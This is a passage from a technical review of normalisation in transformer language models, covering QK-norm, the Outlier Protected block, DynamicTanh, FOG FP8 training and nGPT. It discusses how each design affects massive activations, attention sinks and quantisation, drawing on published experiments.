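QK-norm slightly reduced first-token attention in short texts and slightly increased it in longer ones. Both models saw only 20 billion training tokens, and their average first-token attention at length 512 was only about three times what uniform attention would give. Longer training could produce stronger sinks and a clearer difference. Still, the direct comparison agrees with the calculation above, in which QK-norm easily allows a sink.

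### QK-norm in a pre-norm block

Adding QK-norm to a pre-norm block changes only the inside of the attention branches. The residual stream's update rule stays the same, and the feed-forward branches can still write a spike to the stream in one step.

Qwen3 models combine pre-norm blocks with QK-norm, but an early feed-forward branch still adds a massive activation, or spike, in the 8B and 14B versions. When Sun and colleagues tried each vocabulary item as the first token, 99.93% of items produced a spike in both versions, slightly more than in Llama 2 7B, which has no QK-norm.

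QK-norm also leaves the link between spikes and sinks intact. Normalising the nearly constant key of a spike token changes the key's length but, apart from the effect of the gains, not its direction, so queries can still align with it in every text. QK-norm in a model's specification is therefore not evidence that the residual stream is free of spikes.

### Do spikes exist to steer queries and keys?

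When Sun and colleagues replaced the input norm in their sandwich design with QK-norm, the largest activation fell from 520 to 92. They concluded that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys.

The algebra of RMSNorm makes this conclusion doubtful. Let $r$ be the root mean square of the residual vector $h$. RMSNorm ignores any positive rescaling of its input, so

$$\text{RMSNorm}\!\left(W_K\frac{h}{r}\right)=\text{RMSNorm}(W_Kh)$$

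apart from the tiny constant in the denominator. The gains of the input norm don't alter this, because the model can absorb them into $W_K$. Once a model has QK-norm, removing the input norm therefore makes no difference to how the residual stream determines the queries and keys. A spike can steer their directions as effectively as before. If steering were its main purpose, removing the input norm should not discourage it.

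Removing the input norm does affect the values and the feed-forward branches, which then receive a spike at full size. A sink usually needs a short value vector so that it contributes little to the output, and a large spike makes this harder unless the value matrix maps the spike channels to nearly zero. The drop to 92 may therefore be due more to the values than to the queries and keys.

Adding QK-norm does remove one thing a spike could otherwise influence, the length of the key. Spikes might therefore exist to control key length, and a model with QK-norm would no longer need them. Existing models count against this version too:

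| Model | QK-norm | Norm on all branch inputs | Output norm | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | no | yes | no | yes, up to 2,622 |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | yes | no | yes, above 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes, above 65,000 |
| Sun and colleagues' sandwich model | no | yes | yes | yes, up to 520 |
| Sun and colleagues' QK-norm variant | yes | no | yes | largest value 92 |
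| OLMo 2 7B | yes | no | yes | none found |

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have both QK-norm and large spikes. The two models without massive activations combine QK-norm with an output norm and leave the values and feed-forward inputs unnormalised. The released models also differ in many other ways, including their data and learned gains, so the table cannot identify the cause. It does suggest that anyone who wants the QK-norm variant's result should copy the whole arrangement.

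Some evidence supports Sun and colleagues' view. When they reduced the width of all 32 heads in their pre-norm baseline from 128 to 8, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 291 and the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.1%. Spikes evidently depend on attention capacity, but the change narrowed the value vectors as well as the queries and keys, and perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. A better test would add QK-norm to the sandwich model while keeping its input norm. A largest activation near 92 would support their view, while one near 520 would point to the values and feed-forward inputs.

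### Outliers inside queries and keys

During text generation, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Quantising this cache saves memory, but keys also have outliers. According to *OScaR* (2026), channels with unusually large values occur mainly in keys and queries and are milder in values. Some tokens also have query, key and value vectors with unusually small norms, which causes further problems under extreme compression.

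QK-norm should help with the short keys, since the headwise version with gains of 1 gives every key the same length. QK-norm does not help with large channels, because dividing a whole vector by one number leaves its max-median ratio unchanged. A normalised key of width 128 can still have one entry of 11.3 and almost nothing elsewhere.

Gains can make the imbalance worse, since each one multiplies the same channel on every token. *VAR-Q* provides suggestive evidence from models that apply RMSNorm and a learned gain to keys but not to values. It measures what share of the largest 1% of channels for one prompt remain in the largest 1% for all ten prompts in a sample. The share is 53% to 62% for keys and 7% to 14% for values. Fixed gains would produce this pattern, but so could a fixed imbalance in the key weights. Dividing the keys by their gains, before RoPE, and repeating the measurement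 would distinguish between the two explanations.

Engineers can often remove key outliers after training. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026), which stores the cache in 4-bit numbers, first subtracts an average key $\mu$ from every key. This changes all of a query's dot products by the same amount, $-q\cdot\mu$, so the softmax weights stay the same. It then multiplies queries and keys by a Hadamard matrix $H$, a rotation that spreads each channel over all the others. Because $H^\top H=I$,

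$$(Hq)\cdot(Hk)=q\cdot k$$

The key with a single entry of 11.3 becomes 128 entries of magnitude 1, the easiest possible case for quantisation.

A model can also move the gains out of the keys. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for multi-head latent attention (MLA), which caches a compressed vector for each token instead of the full keys. Since $q\cdot(\gamma_k\odot k)=(\gamma_k\odot q)\cdot k$, it applies the key gains to the queries and stores only the compressed vector and a few scaling factors. This is exact for the part of the key without RoPE. Any outlier from the key gains then appears in the queries, which the model doesn't cache. This helps if the aim is to compress the cache, but not if the aim is to run the attention dot product itself in low precision.

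### Limiting the logits without QK-norm

Logit soft-capping, which *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) groups with QK-norm as a way to prevent large logits, applies a smooth limit after the dot product. The usual formula is

$$z'=c\,\tanh(z/c)$$

With a cap $c$ of 50, a logit of 20 becomes 19 and a logit of 200 becomes just under 50. The cap limits logit growth but still allows saturation and attention sinks, since a logit of 20 can already saturate the softmax. Gemma 2 uses soft-capping, yet Owen and colleagues found massive activations in both its 2B and 9B versions, so capping the logits evidently does not prevent spikes in the residual stream.

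QK-clip, which the Kimi team introduced with its Kimi K2 model, instead scales down the query and key weights whenever the largest logit exceeds a threshold during training. For example, if the threshold is 100 and the largest logit is 400, halving both sets of weights brings the logit down to 100. The finished model needs no extra operation. But QK-clip changes only the query and key weights, so like QK-norm in a pre-norm block, it doesn't limit what the branches add to the stream.

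QK-norm has done somewhat better than QK-clip in direct comparisons. When Han and colleagues trained MLA models of 400 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, average accuracy over eight tasks was 46.33% with QK-norm and 44.75% with QK-clip. At a deliberately excessive learning rate of 0.02, the QK-clip model failed at step 884, while the QK-norm model continued to improve. However, Han and colleagues were testing their own version of QK-norm, and Tao and colleagues found a smaller gap at 370 million parameters, 45.91% against 45.46%. Both studies judged the methods by training behaviour and accuracy, which do not indicate whether there are spikes in the residual stream.

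Normalising only the keys may be enough to keep training stable. In *QUEST* (2026), the standard image model crashed after about 20,000 iterations, while a version with normalised keys and unnormalised queries kept its logits stable. Leaving the queries unnormalised still lets each token control how sharply it focuses its attention.

Tao and colleagues propose a different replacement, QK-MAP, which passes the attention input through sines and cosines before computing queries and keys. These features have a fixed total length, but their pattern changes with the size of the input, so the model keeps the information that QK-norm removes. At 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.86, slightly lower than for both the model with QK-norm and the model without it. First-token attention at a length of 512 was 3.4%, against 4.2% with QK-norm, so the sink weakened but did not disappear. Tao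 and colleagues did not measure massive activations.

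## Blocks without normalisation layers

Some designs remove the norm layers and keep training stable by other means, whereas post-norm, sandwich norm and QK-norm all keep norm layers or add new ones. The Outlier Protected (OP) block replaces each role of the norm layers separately, while DynamicTanh replaces each norm layer with a bounded function. Both greatly reduce outliers in the residual stream. However, removing norm layers accounts for only part of the OP block's effect, and a later design based on it restores some of them.

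### How the Outlier Protected block works

He and colleagues start from a pre-norm block and delete the norm layers in front of both branches, as well as the final one before the prediction. The new block is

$$\hat h=h+\beta_{\text{attn}}\,\text{Attn}(h),\qquad h'=\hat h+\beta_{\text{ffn}}\,\text{FFN}(\alpha_{\text{ffn}}\,\hat h)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream entering the block, $\beta_{\text{attn}}$ and $\beta_{\text{ffn}}$ are small scaling factors and $\alpha_{\text{ffn}}$ is an optional one. The attention branch normally uses QK-norm, which is still a norm layer. The block is free of norm layers only in the sense that none acts on the residual stream or on a whole branch's input or output.

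The two $\beta$ factors keep the stream from growing too fast with depth. Suppose each branch's output has the same variance as its input and is uncorrelated with it. Adding the output unscaled would double the variance, so the 48 branches of a 24-layer model would multiply it by $2^{48}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$. Pre-norm avoids this by normalising each branch's input, so that each branch adds a roughly fixed amount. In the OP block, each addition multiplies the variance by $1+\beta^2$, so with $\beta=1/\sqrt{48}$ the variance grows by a factor of only $(1+1/48)^{48}\approx2.7$ over all 48 branches.

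He et al. specify a scale of order $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$ for each residual branch. They used 0.3 in six-layer models and 0.2 in twelve-layer ones, close to $1/\sqrt{\text{number of branches}}$. Their 24-layer and 32-layer models used trainable scales that started at 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. In the largest runs, each channel had its own learned factor. These factors belong in any check for outliers, as do the gains of an output norm.

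Pre-norm also keeps the attention logits from growing with the residual stream. Without a norm layer, doubling the stream quadruples every logit, because queries and keys are both proportional to the branch input. This growth can cause entropy collapse. Either QK-norm or soft-capping the logits with a tanh prevents it.

The factor $\alpha_{\text{ffn}}$ keeps the inputs of the feed-forward nonlinearity near 1. This matters for GeLU, which is almost linear for very small inputs and so adds little nonlinearity. ReLU doesn't need the factor because scaling its input only scales its output. He et al. also multiply the embeddings by 50 because they start with a standard deviation of 0.02, which the first norm layer of a pre-norm model would have corrected.

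### Which parts of the block matter

He and colleagues tested the limit on logits in models of 320 million parameters, which they trained on 3.3 billion tokens of books:

| Design | Learning rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 0.001 | 16.2 |
| Pre-norm with QK-norm | 0.001 | 16.0 |
| No norm layers, scaled branches, no limit on logits | 0.0003 | 17.4 |
| The same | 0.001 | 16.6 |
| OP block with QK-norm | 0.001 | 16.2 |
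| OP block with tanh cap | 0.001 | 16.4 |

The run with a perplexity of 16.6 used Flash Attention, an efficient implementation that subtracts the largest logit before computing the softmax. Training failed with a simpler implementation. In a smaller model trained on program code, attention entropy collapsed and training failed without a limit on the logits. Scaling the branches is therefore not enough to replace norm layers in a transformer.

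In the table, the OP block matches plain pre-norm, but only the OP block has QK-norm, so this usual comparison slightly favours it. When both have QK-norm, the model with norm layers is better by 0.2. Each design was run only once, so the difference may be noise.

A second ablation changes the pre-norm block into the OP block in steps, using models with 130 million parameters. The last column gives the peak kurtosis of the stream entering the second of six blocks, with the standard deviation over three seeds. All rows except the first use scaled branches.

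| Design | QK-norm | Norm before queries and keys | Norm before values | Norm before feed-forward | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | no | yes | yes | yes | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
| Scaled branches | no | yes | yes | yes | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
| All norms | yes | yes | yes | yes | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| Attention norms | yes | yes | yes | no | 11.8 ± 8.0 |
| QK-norm and value norm | yes | no | yes | no | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
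| Query and key norms | yes | yes | no | no | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
| Input norm for queries and keys only | no | yes | no | no | 64.0 ± 49.5 |
| OP block | yes | no | no | no | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

Adding scaled branches and QK-norm while keeping every pre-norm layer lowered kurtosis from 132 to 12.7. Removing the pre-norm layers lowered it further, to 4.3. Most of the OP block's benefit at this scale therefore comes from the scaled branches and QK-norm. The large spikes in Qwen3, which also has QK-norm, are consistent with this result because Qwen3 is a standard pre-norm model that adds its branches at full size.

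Of the deleted layers, the one before the values seems to matter most. Removing it lowered kurtosis from 11.8 to 2.5 in one pair of models and from 6.4 to 4.3 in another. The norm before the feed-forward branch made little difference. The norm before the queries and keys is redundant when QK-norm follows it, except for its gains. Adding it raised kurtosis in one pair and lowered it in another, which gives an idea of the noise. These results support the suspicion that Sun and colleagues' QK-norm variant had small spikes partly because its values were unnormalised.

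He and colleagues suggest that the value and feed-forward norms encourage outliers because they make a branch's output independent of the size of the stream. Without these norms, doubling the stream doubles the output. The two designs with the lowest kurtosis have this property, but it isn't sufficient for low kurtosis, because the design with an average peak of 64, which lacks QK-norm, has it too.

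### How far the results scale

On the book data, the OP block had a perplexity of 18.9 at 100 million parameters, against 19.1 for pre-norm, and the two designs tied at 320 million (16.2) and 1.2 billion (13.9). The largest models were trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Kurtosis was usually lower in the OP model, by up to four orders of magnitude in some layers early in training.

These kurtosis figures are not comparable, because He and colleagues measured the output of the norm layer in the pre-norm model but the raw stream in the OP model, which has no norm layer there. The ablation provides cleaner evidence, because they measured the streams of its 130-million-parameter models directly.

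They then trained on web text, with every hyperparameter tuned for pre-norm. At 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, the OP block closely matched pre-norm's loss and had at least ten times lower kurtosis throughout. At 7 billion parameters the losses also matched, and the OP block's peak kurtosis, averaged over layers, was under 10, compared with more than 600 for pre-norm. Increasing AdamW's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ also brought pre-norm's peak kurtosis under 10, but the model then learned much more slowly.

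He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter models on only 6 billion tokens, fewer than one per parameter. That was enough for severe outliers to appear in the pre-norm model, but not to establish where kurtosis would settle in the OP model, because kurtosis usually kept rising during training in the smaller OP models. Both 7-billion-parameter models also used GeLU instead of SwiGLU, which they considered a separate source of outliers.

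### Separating the block from the optimiser

For the int8 experiment, He and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small architecture from Meta, on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. Each row below keeps the changes to the training settings made in the rows above it, except that the last row returns $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ and replaces AdamW with SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated coordinates.

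| Settings | Pre-norm: kurtosis | Pre-norm: perplexity, 16/32-bit | Pre-norm: perplexity, int8 | OP: kurtosis | OP: perplexity, 16/32-bit | OP: perplexity, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
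| SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The right comparison for SOAP is the third row, which has the same learning rate and the same $\epsilon$. Subtracting the perplexity before conversion isolates the damage from int8:

| Optimiser | Pre-norm | OP block |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | +43.6 | +0.64 |
| SOAP | +1.63 | +0.16 |

Changing either the block or the optimiser alone removes most of the damage. With AdamW, replacing the pre-norm block with an OP block cuts the increase by a factor of 68. With pre-norm, replacing AdamW with SOAP cuts it by a factor of 27. SOAP can therefore provide much of the benefit when the architecture must stay pre-norm, although it needs more computation per step. It can add little in int8 if the model already uses an OP block.

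The exact size of the pre-norm damage is uncertain. The default figure of 63.4 has a standard deviation of 50.1 over three random samples of the data used to set the quantisation range, while the OP figure of 16.01 varies by only 0.01. The models also differed in more than pre-norm, since only the OP models had QK-norm and enlarged embeddings.

### Outliers that remain in OP models

Kurtosis in the OP block still rises during training, to a maximum of about 20 at 1.2 billion parameters. He and colleagues link the rise to growing similarity between tokens, which fits their identity relating the two. Kurtosis is similar in both designs at the input of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into predictions. He and colleagues suggest that the outliers there come partly from the prediction task itself. The int8 results don't test the unembedding, which the quantisation recipe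 leaves in higher precision.

Restoring only the final norm layer raised perplexity by 0.1. It also raised kurtosis and token similarity in the last few blocks before it, but hardly affected earlier blocks, which suggests that a norm layer can promote outliers in the blocks just before it.

In image classification, the advantage is smaller and may reverse. The average kurtosis of a pre-norm vision transformer peaked at about 20, compared with 4.5 for the OP version, but was lower than the OP version's by the end of training.

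He et al. measured activation outliers with kurtosis and the max-median ratio, but did not measure attention sinks. A model with QK-norm can still have a strong sink, so we can't tell from low kurtosis in an OP model whether its heads still attend to the first token.

### DynamicTanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, took a different approach. They plotted the outputs of LayerNorm against its inputs in trained image and speech models. In deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve, with about 99% of them in the nearly straight middle and a few extreme values squashed at the ends. They replaced each norm layer with a function of the same shape:

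$$\text{DyT}(x)_j=\gamma_j\tanh(\alpha x_j)+\beta_j$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the usual gain and bias for each channel, and $\alpha$ is one learned number for the whole layer. The function acts on each entry separately and computes no mean or root mean square.

The bounded shape of tanh is essential. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh from two image models and kept $\alpha$, training diverged after reaching accuracies of 58.5% and 61.0%. The same models reached 80.3% and 82.5% with tanh. SkipInit, an earlier method that scales the branches and has no norm layers, reached 74.1% on the larger model, compared with 82.3% for LayerNorm. The OP ablations also found that branch scaling is not enough.

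DynamicTanh also worked in large language models. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Final losses were within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm, and average scores on 15 tasks were identical to three decimal places. These tests were at a far larger scale than those of the OP block, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure outliers or sinks in these models.

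Language models needed two adjustments, a learned scale after the embedding and careful tuning of the starting value of $\alpha$. The best starting value depended on width and hardly at all on depth:

| Width | Best initial $\alpha$, attention | Best initial $\alpha$, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

### What a bounded function does to a spike

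RMSNorm and DynamicTanh both shrink a spike, but they treat the token's other channels differently. *LENS* (2026) writes DynamicTanh as a scale that depends on the input, and RMSNorm fits the same form. Leaving out gains and biases, the scale for channel $j$ is

$$\text{RMSNorm: }\frac{1}{\text{rms}(x)}\qquad\qquad\text{DynamicTanh: }\frac{\tanh(\alpha x_j)}{x_j}$$

The first scale is shared by all channels, so a spike in one of them shrinks all the others. The second depends only on the channel itself. (*LENS* replaces the tanh with a cubic approximation, which is accurate only for small inputs and therefore fails for outliers.)

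In trained image models, Zhu and colleagues found that $\alpha$ stays close to the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. In the earlier example of 4,096 tokens at width 4,096, where every entry has magnitude 1 except for a single spike of 3,818, this would put $\alpha$ at about 0.73, because averaging over the whole layer limits the effect of one spiking token.

| Entry on the spike token | After RMSNorm | After DynamicTanh |
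|---|---|---|
| 3,818 | 64 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.62 |

After DynamicTanh, the spike is only 1.6 times as large as the values in neighbouring channels. Two spike tokens whose other channels are unrelated would have a cosine similarity close to zero, whereas with RMSNorm it would be nearly 1.

To recreate RMSNorm's sparse vector, with the spike channel holding 90% of the token's squared length, the model would need a gain of about 120 on that channel. The gain would apply to the same channel on every token, creating an outlier feature at the branch input. The model could also learn large gains on every channel and a very small $\alpha$, which would make the tanh nearly linear and let much of the spike through. The protection therefore depends on the learned parameters as well as the formula.

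With a bounded function, larger spikes also bring little benefit. At $\alpha=0.73$, a value of 4 already produces 0.99, so a value of 4,000 has practically the same effect on the branch. If massive activations exist to weaken gradients at the sink, as Chen and colleagues propose, they also do this poorly under DynamicTanh, because a large entry weakens the gradient only in its own channel, whereas under RMSNorm it weakens the gradient for the whole token.

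Measurements agree that spikes become much smaller. Owen and colleagues trained Llama models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without DynamicTanh:

| Design | Largest activation | Median activation | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| RMSNorm with variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| DynamicTanh with variance rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

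Variance rescaling keeps the standard deviation of the weights at a fixed target during training. With it, the DynamicTanh model matched the plain baseline, and Owen and colleagues say this combination preserves performance. But rescaling helped the RMSNorm model more, so the rescaled DynamicTanh model was 2.2 points worse than the rescaled RMSNorm model. Their DynamicTanh model was also sensitive to the initial size of its weights, and did drastically worse at every size they tried except the one they used.

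The largest value, 47, is still 26 times the median of 1.8. If values this large occurred in the same channel on most tokens, they would form a substantial outlier feature, but the largest magnitude alone doesn't show whether they do. This matters less for quantisation than it would in an OP block, because the inputs to the matrices after DynamicTanh cannot exceed its gain plus its bias, whereas the matrices in an OP block take the residual stream directly as input.

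### Why attention sinks persist

Attention remained concentrated in Owen and colleagues' DynamicTanh model, though less strongly than in the baseline. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, DynamicTanh raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. The changes went in opposite directions, perhaps because the experiments used different models and measures, but the sinks persisted in both.

Owen and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that norm layers are important in giving spike tokens their distinctive keys. Norm layers are one way to produce such keys, but a head can also identify the first token without a sparse vector. Suppose that token always has values of magnitude 4 in 50 channels, with the same pattern of signs in every text. DynamicTanh turns them into values close to 1 in magnitude. If a key sums these channels after multiplying each by its sign in that pattern, the result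 is about 50 for the first token but typically only about 4.4 for an ordinary token whose signs are unrelated. This gives a clear signal without any activation larger than 4. Because the softmax is unchanged, training still favours using such a signal.

### Successors to DynamicTanh

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for a better elementwise function and chose the error function:

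$$\text{Derf}(x)_j=\gamma_j\,\text{erf}(\alpha x_j+s)+\beta_j$$

with a learned shift $s$ that starts at zero. It replaces norm layers one for one, as DynamicTanh does. The error function approaches its limits faster than tanh, reaching 0.995 at an input of 2, where tanh reaches 0.964. It still treats every channel separately, so a spike cannot shrink its neighbours here either.

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) analyses both functions before training, including the choice of the initial $\alpha$. *SCALAR* (2025) uses DynamicTanh for a reason unrelated to outliers. Because DynamicTanh is elementwise, it is feasible to calculate how each output of a feed-forward block responds to each input, which helps in studying small language models.

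### FP8 training and the return of the norm layer

The OP block was designed to make finished models easy to quantise. Training in 8 bits is harder, because rounding errors feed back into the weights at every step. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) tried to use the OP block for 8-bit training in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* and ended up with a different architecture, FOG ("fast and outlier-guarded").

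The 8-bit floating-point format FP8 has a version for the forward pass with four exponent bits, three bits of precision and a largest value of 448. Its values are closer together near zero, so one outlier does less harm than in int8. If the largest entry of a tensor is 3,818, scaling it to 448 leaves an entry of 1 with its full three bits, and only entries below about 0.008 round to zero. Sudden growth is more dangerous because Hernández-Cano and colleagues, to save time, set each tensor's scale from its largest magnitudes over the last 1,024 steps. An activation that outgrows this record exceeds the format's range.

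Earlier FP8 recipes usually kept the attention dot products in 16 bits. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put these into FP8 as well, and every existing architecture they tried diverged within 20 billion tokens:

| Architecture | 390 million parameters | 1.5 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.7 billion tokens | 1.1 billion | 6.6 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 3.3 billion tokens | 15.9 billion | not reported |

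The OP block also diverged. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that its QK-norm gains exploded in low precision. Weight decay usually doesn't apply to these gains, and adding a penalty on their size only delayed the failure. This is an example of a moved outlier, since checking only the residual stream would not cover these gains.

Freezing the gains kept the model stable until the learning rate began to fall, about 42 billion tokens into a run of roughly 50 billion. The model then diverged as well, with kurtosis rising most in the queries, keys and values of the later layers. Training got through this phase only with an RMSNorm added to the output of each branch.

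Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this post-normalisation, but it is the output norm described earlier, so FOG is closer to OLMo 2 than to a network without norm layers. Unlike OLMo 2, FOG freezes the QK-norm gains, starts the output gains at one over the square root of the number of layers, avoids SwiGLU and has no final norm layer. OLMo 2 diverged, so at least one of these differences must affect stability.

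Freezing the gains also fixes the largest possible attention logit. In the 390-million-parameter model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues doubled the usual factor in front of the dot product. This limits the logits to about 22.6 for heads of width 128, which is still more than large enough for an attention sink.

FOG has three variants. FOG-opt uses GeLU, FOG-max uses a newer activation function called xIELU, and FOG-flash uses GeLU and replaces QK-norm with a tanh on the queries and keys. At 1.5 billion parameters and 125 billion tokens, they scored as follows on nine tasks, with a standard error of 0.3:

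| Model | Average, 16-bit training | Average, FP8 training including attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design | 46.1 | diverged |
| FOG-max | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| FOG-opt | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| FOG-flash | 45.7 | 44.9 |

FOG-max and FOG-opt match the baseline. FOG-flash scores 1.2 points below it in FP8, so the claim that all variants perform comparably is somewhat overstated. FOG-max scores higher in FP8 than in 16 bits. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so differences of about one point may partly reflect variation between training runs.

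In the longest run, a FOG-max model with 1.5 billion parameters trained stably on 420 billion tokens. This run did not include learning-rate decay, the phase in which the OP block with frozen gains had failed, but the 125-billion-token runs did. At 8 billion parameters, the FOG models matched the loss of the 16-bit Llama baseline, but over only 20 billion tokens. The final projection to the vocabulary stayed in 16 bits throughout.

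Kurtosis was up to several orders of magnitude lower than in a pre-norm model with a gated feed-forward branch. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compute kurtosis for each token and then average, so a spike on a single token barely changes the result. Their figures are therefore good evidence against outlier features but weak evidence against massive activations. Kurtosis also gave early warning of one failed run. The kurtosis of queries, keys and values deviated from its usual trajectory after 3 billion tokens, while the gradient norm began to spike at about 12 billion and the loss diverged at about 15 billion.

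### Why most large models still have norm layers

Developers rarely explain in public why they keep norm layers. The clearest documented case comes from *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open multilingual models from Switzerland. After about 8 trillion tokens, the developers switched the linear layers of the 8-billion-parameter model to FP8, which made training 26% faster. The loss rose by only about 0.01 at first, but after another 300 billion tokens it rose more substantially, and they returned to 16 bits. According to *Apertus*, the work on FOG took place after this training run had started. Developers cannot easily change the architecture during a run, so the timing is enough to explain why they kept the norm layers.

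Published experiments show other practical obstacles, although these may not have influenced any laboratory's decision. DynamicTanh adds a setting that needs tuning, the initial value of $\alpha$. The best value outside attention falls by a factor of 20 as width increases from 1,024 to 8,192, and Zhu and colleagues tuned it for each Llama model with runs of 30 billion tokens. But DynamicTanh also shortened training time by 8.2% and inference time by 7.8% in their test of the 7-billion-parameter model.

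FOG's speed advantage also depends on what it is compared with. At 8 billion parameters, it processed 35.5% to 40.2% more tokens per second than a 16-bit Llama model. But a Llama model with a modified SwiGLU, which kept its norm layers and used FP8 only outside the attention dot products, was 34.3% faster than the 16-bit model. At 1.5 billion parameters, the modified Llama was slightly faster than every FOG variant. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that future transformer improvements may not be compatible with FOG, so a developer who adopts it might have to repeat the stability work.

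Changing the training loss may also make architectural changes unnecessary. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss term that penalises extreme activations. It reports that standard architectures then train in FP8 with performance comparable to 16-bit training, and with 36% higher throughput, about the same gain as FOG's.

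## The normalised transformer on the hypersphere

Post-norm fixes the length of the residual stream, and QK-norm fixes the lengths of queries and keys. The normalised transformer, introduced by a team at NVIDIA in *nGPT* (2024), does both and also fixes the lengths of the weight vectors. Every token's hidden state and every vector that makes up a weight matrix has length 1, so these vectors lie on a hypersphere, the many-dimensional counterpart of a sphere's surface. No entry of the residual stream can exceed 1 in magnitude, so an activation in the thousands is impossible there. But one channel can still hold nearly all of a vector's length, so the design alone doesn't rule out outliers.

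### Converting a standard transformer

The conversion starts from a pre-norm model with SwiGLU feed-forward branches and deletes all its norm layers, including the final one. In their place nGPT uses a plain division by length:

$$\text{Norm}(x)=\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

This function has no gains, so a large gain cannot undo it, as seems to happen in Gemma 3.

After every optimiser step, the training code also rescales each vector in the embedding, attention, feed-forward and output matrices to length 1, along the dimension that matches the residual stream. Each entry of a raw query, key or value is then a dot product of two unit vectors, which is a cosine between −1 and 1. Many optimisers keep their own copy of the weights, and a common bug is to normalise only the copy that the model uses.

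A new rule replaces the residual sum. For the attention branch it is

$$h\leftarrow\text{Norm}\Big(h+\alpha_A\odot\big(\text{Norm}(\text{Attn}(h))-h\big)\Big)$$

and the feed-forward branch follows the same rule with its own $\alpha_M$. The branch proposes a point on the hypersphere, the stream moves part of the way towards it in a straight line, and the outer Norm returns the result to the surface. The vector $\alpha$ holds a learned step size for each channel. Step sizes start at 0.05. In a trained model of 0.5 billion parameters they averaged 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for the feed-forward branches. Moving along the curved surface instead of a straight line gave comparable results but made each training step 10% slower.

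Queries and keys get a form of QK-norm with one learned scale vector $s_{qk}$ per head:

$$\hat q=s_{qk}\odot\text{Norm}(q),\qquad \hat k=s_{qk}\odot\text{Norm}(k),\qquad z_{i,j}=\sqrt{d_h}\;\hat q_i\cdot\hat k_j$$

nGPT multiplies the query-key dot product by $\sqrt{d_h}$, whereas a standard transformer divides by it. The dot product of two random unit vectors of width $d_h$ has a variance of $1/d_h$, so multiplying by $\sqrt{d_h}$ makes the variance 1.

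The feed-forward branch has a similar problem with small numbers. At width 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors has an average magnitude of about 0.012. SiLU is almost linear for such inputs, so the branch would lose most of its nonlinearity. The conversion therefore rescales both intermediate vectors before combining them:

$$u\leftarrow s_u\odot u,\qquad \nu\leftarrow\sqrt d\;s_\nu\odot\nu,\qquad \text{output}=W_{\text{down}}\big(u\odot\text{SiLU}(\nu)\big)$$

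The output logits also need scaling. Each one is the dot product of two unit vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the correct item in a vocabulary of 32,000 had a logit of 1 and all others had 0, it would get a probability below 0.01%. To allow confident predictions, the model multiplies the logits by a learned vector $s_z$ with one entry per vocabulary item.

Finally, the recipe drops weight decay, because the weight vectors can no longer grow, and learning-rate warm-up.

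### How much faster nGPT trains

The NVIDIA team proposed nGPT to speed up training, not to remove outliers. In 2024 they reported that models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters reached a given loss in about 4 times fewer steps with texts of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer with 4,000 and 20 times fewer with 8,000. Each step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens, so training at that length was about 5.6 times faster.

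Later comparisons found much smaller savings. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison with 0.5 billion parameters. Their losses on the original dataset matched the published ones, but on a larger dataset nGPT was only 1.8 times as fast as a plain transformer and 1.29 times as fast as one with QK-norm. They suggest that differences in data, training length, settings or code could explain the gap. The original runs went through about 9 billion tokens of web text up to 50 times, while theirs used each token at most once.

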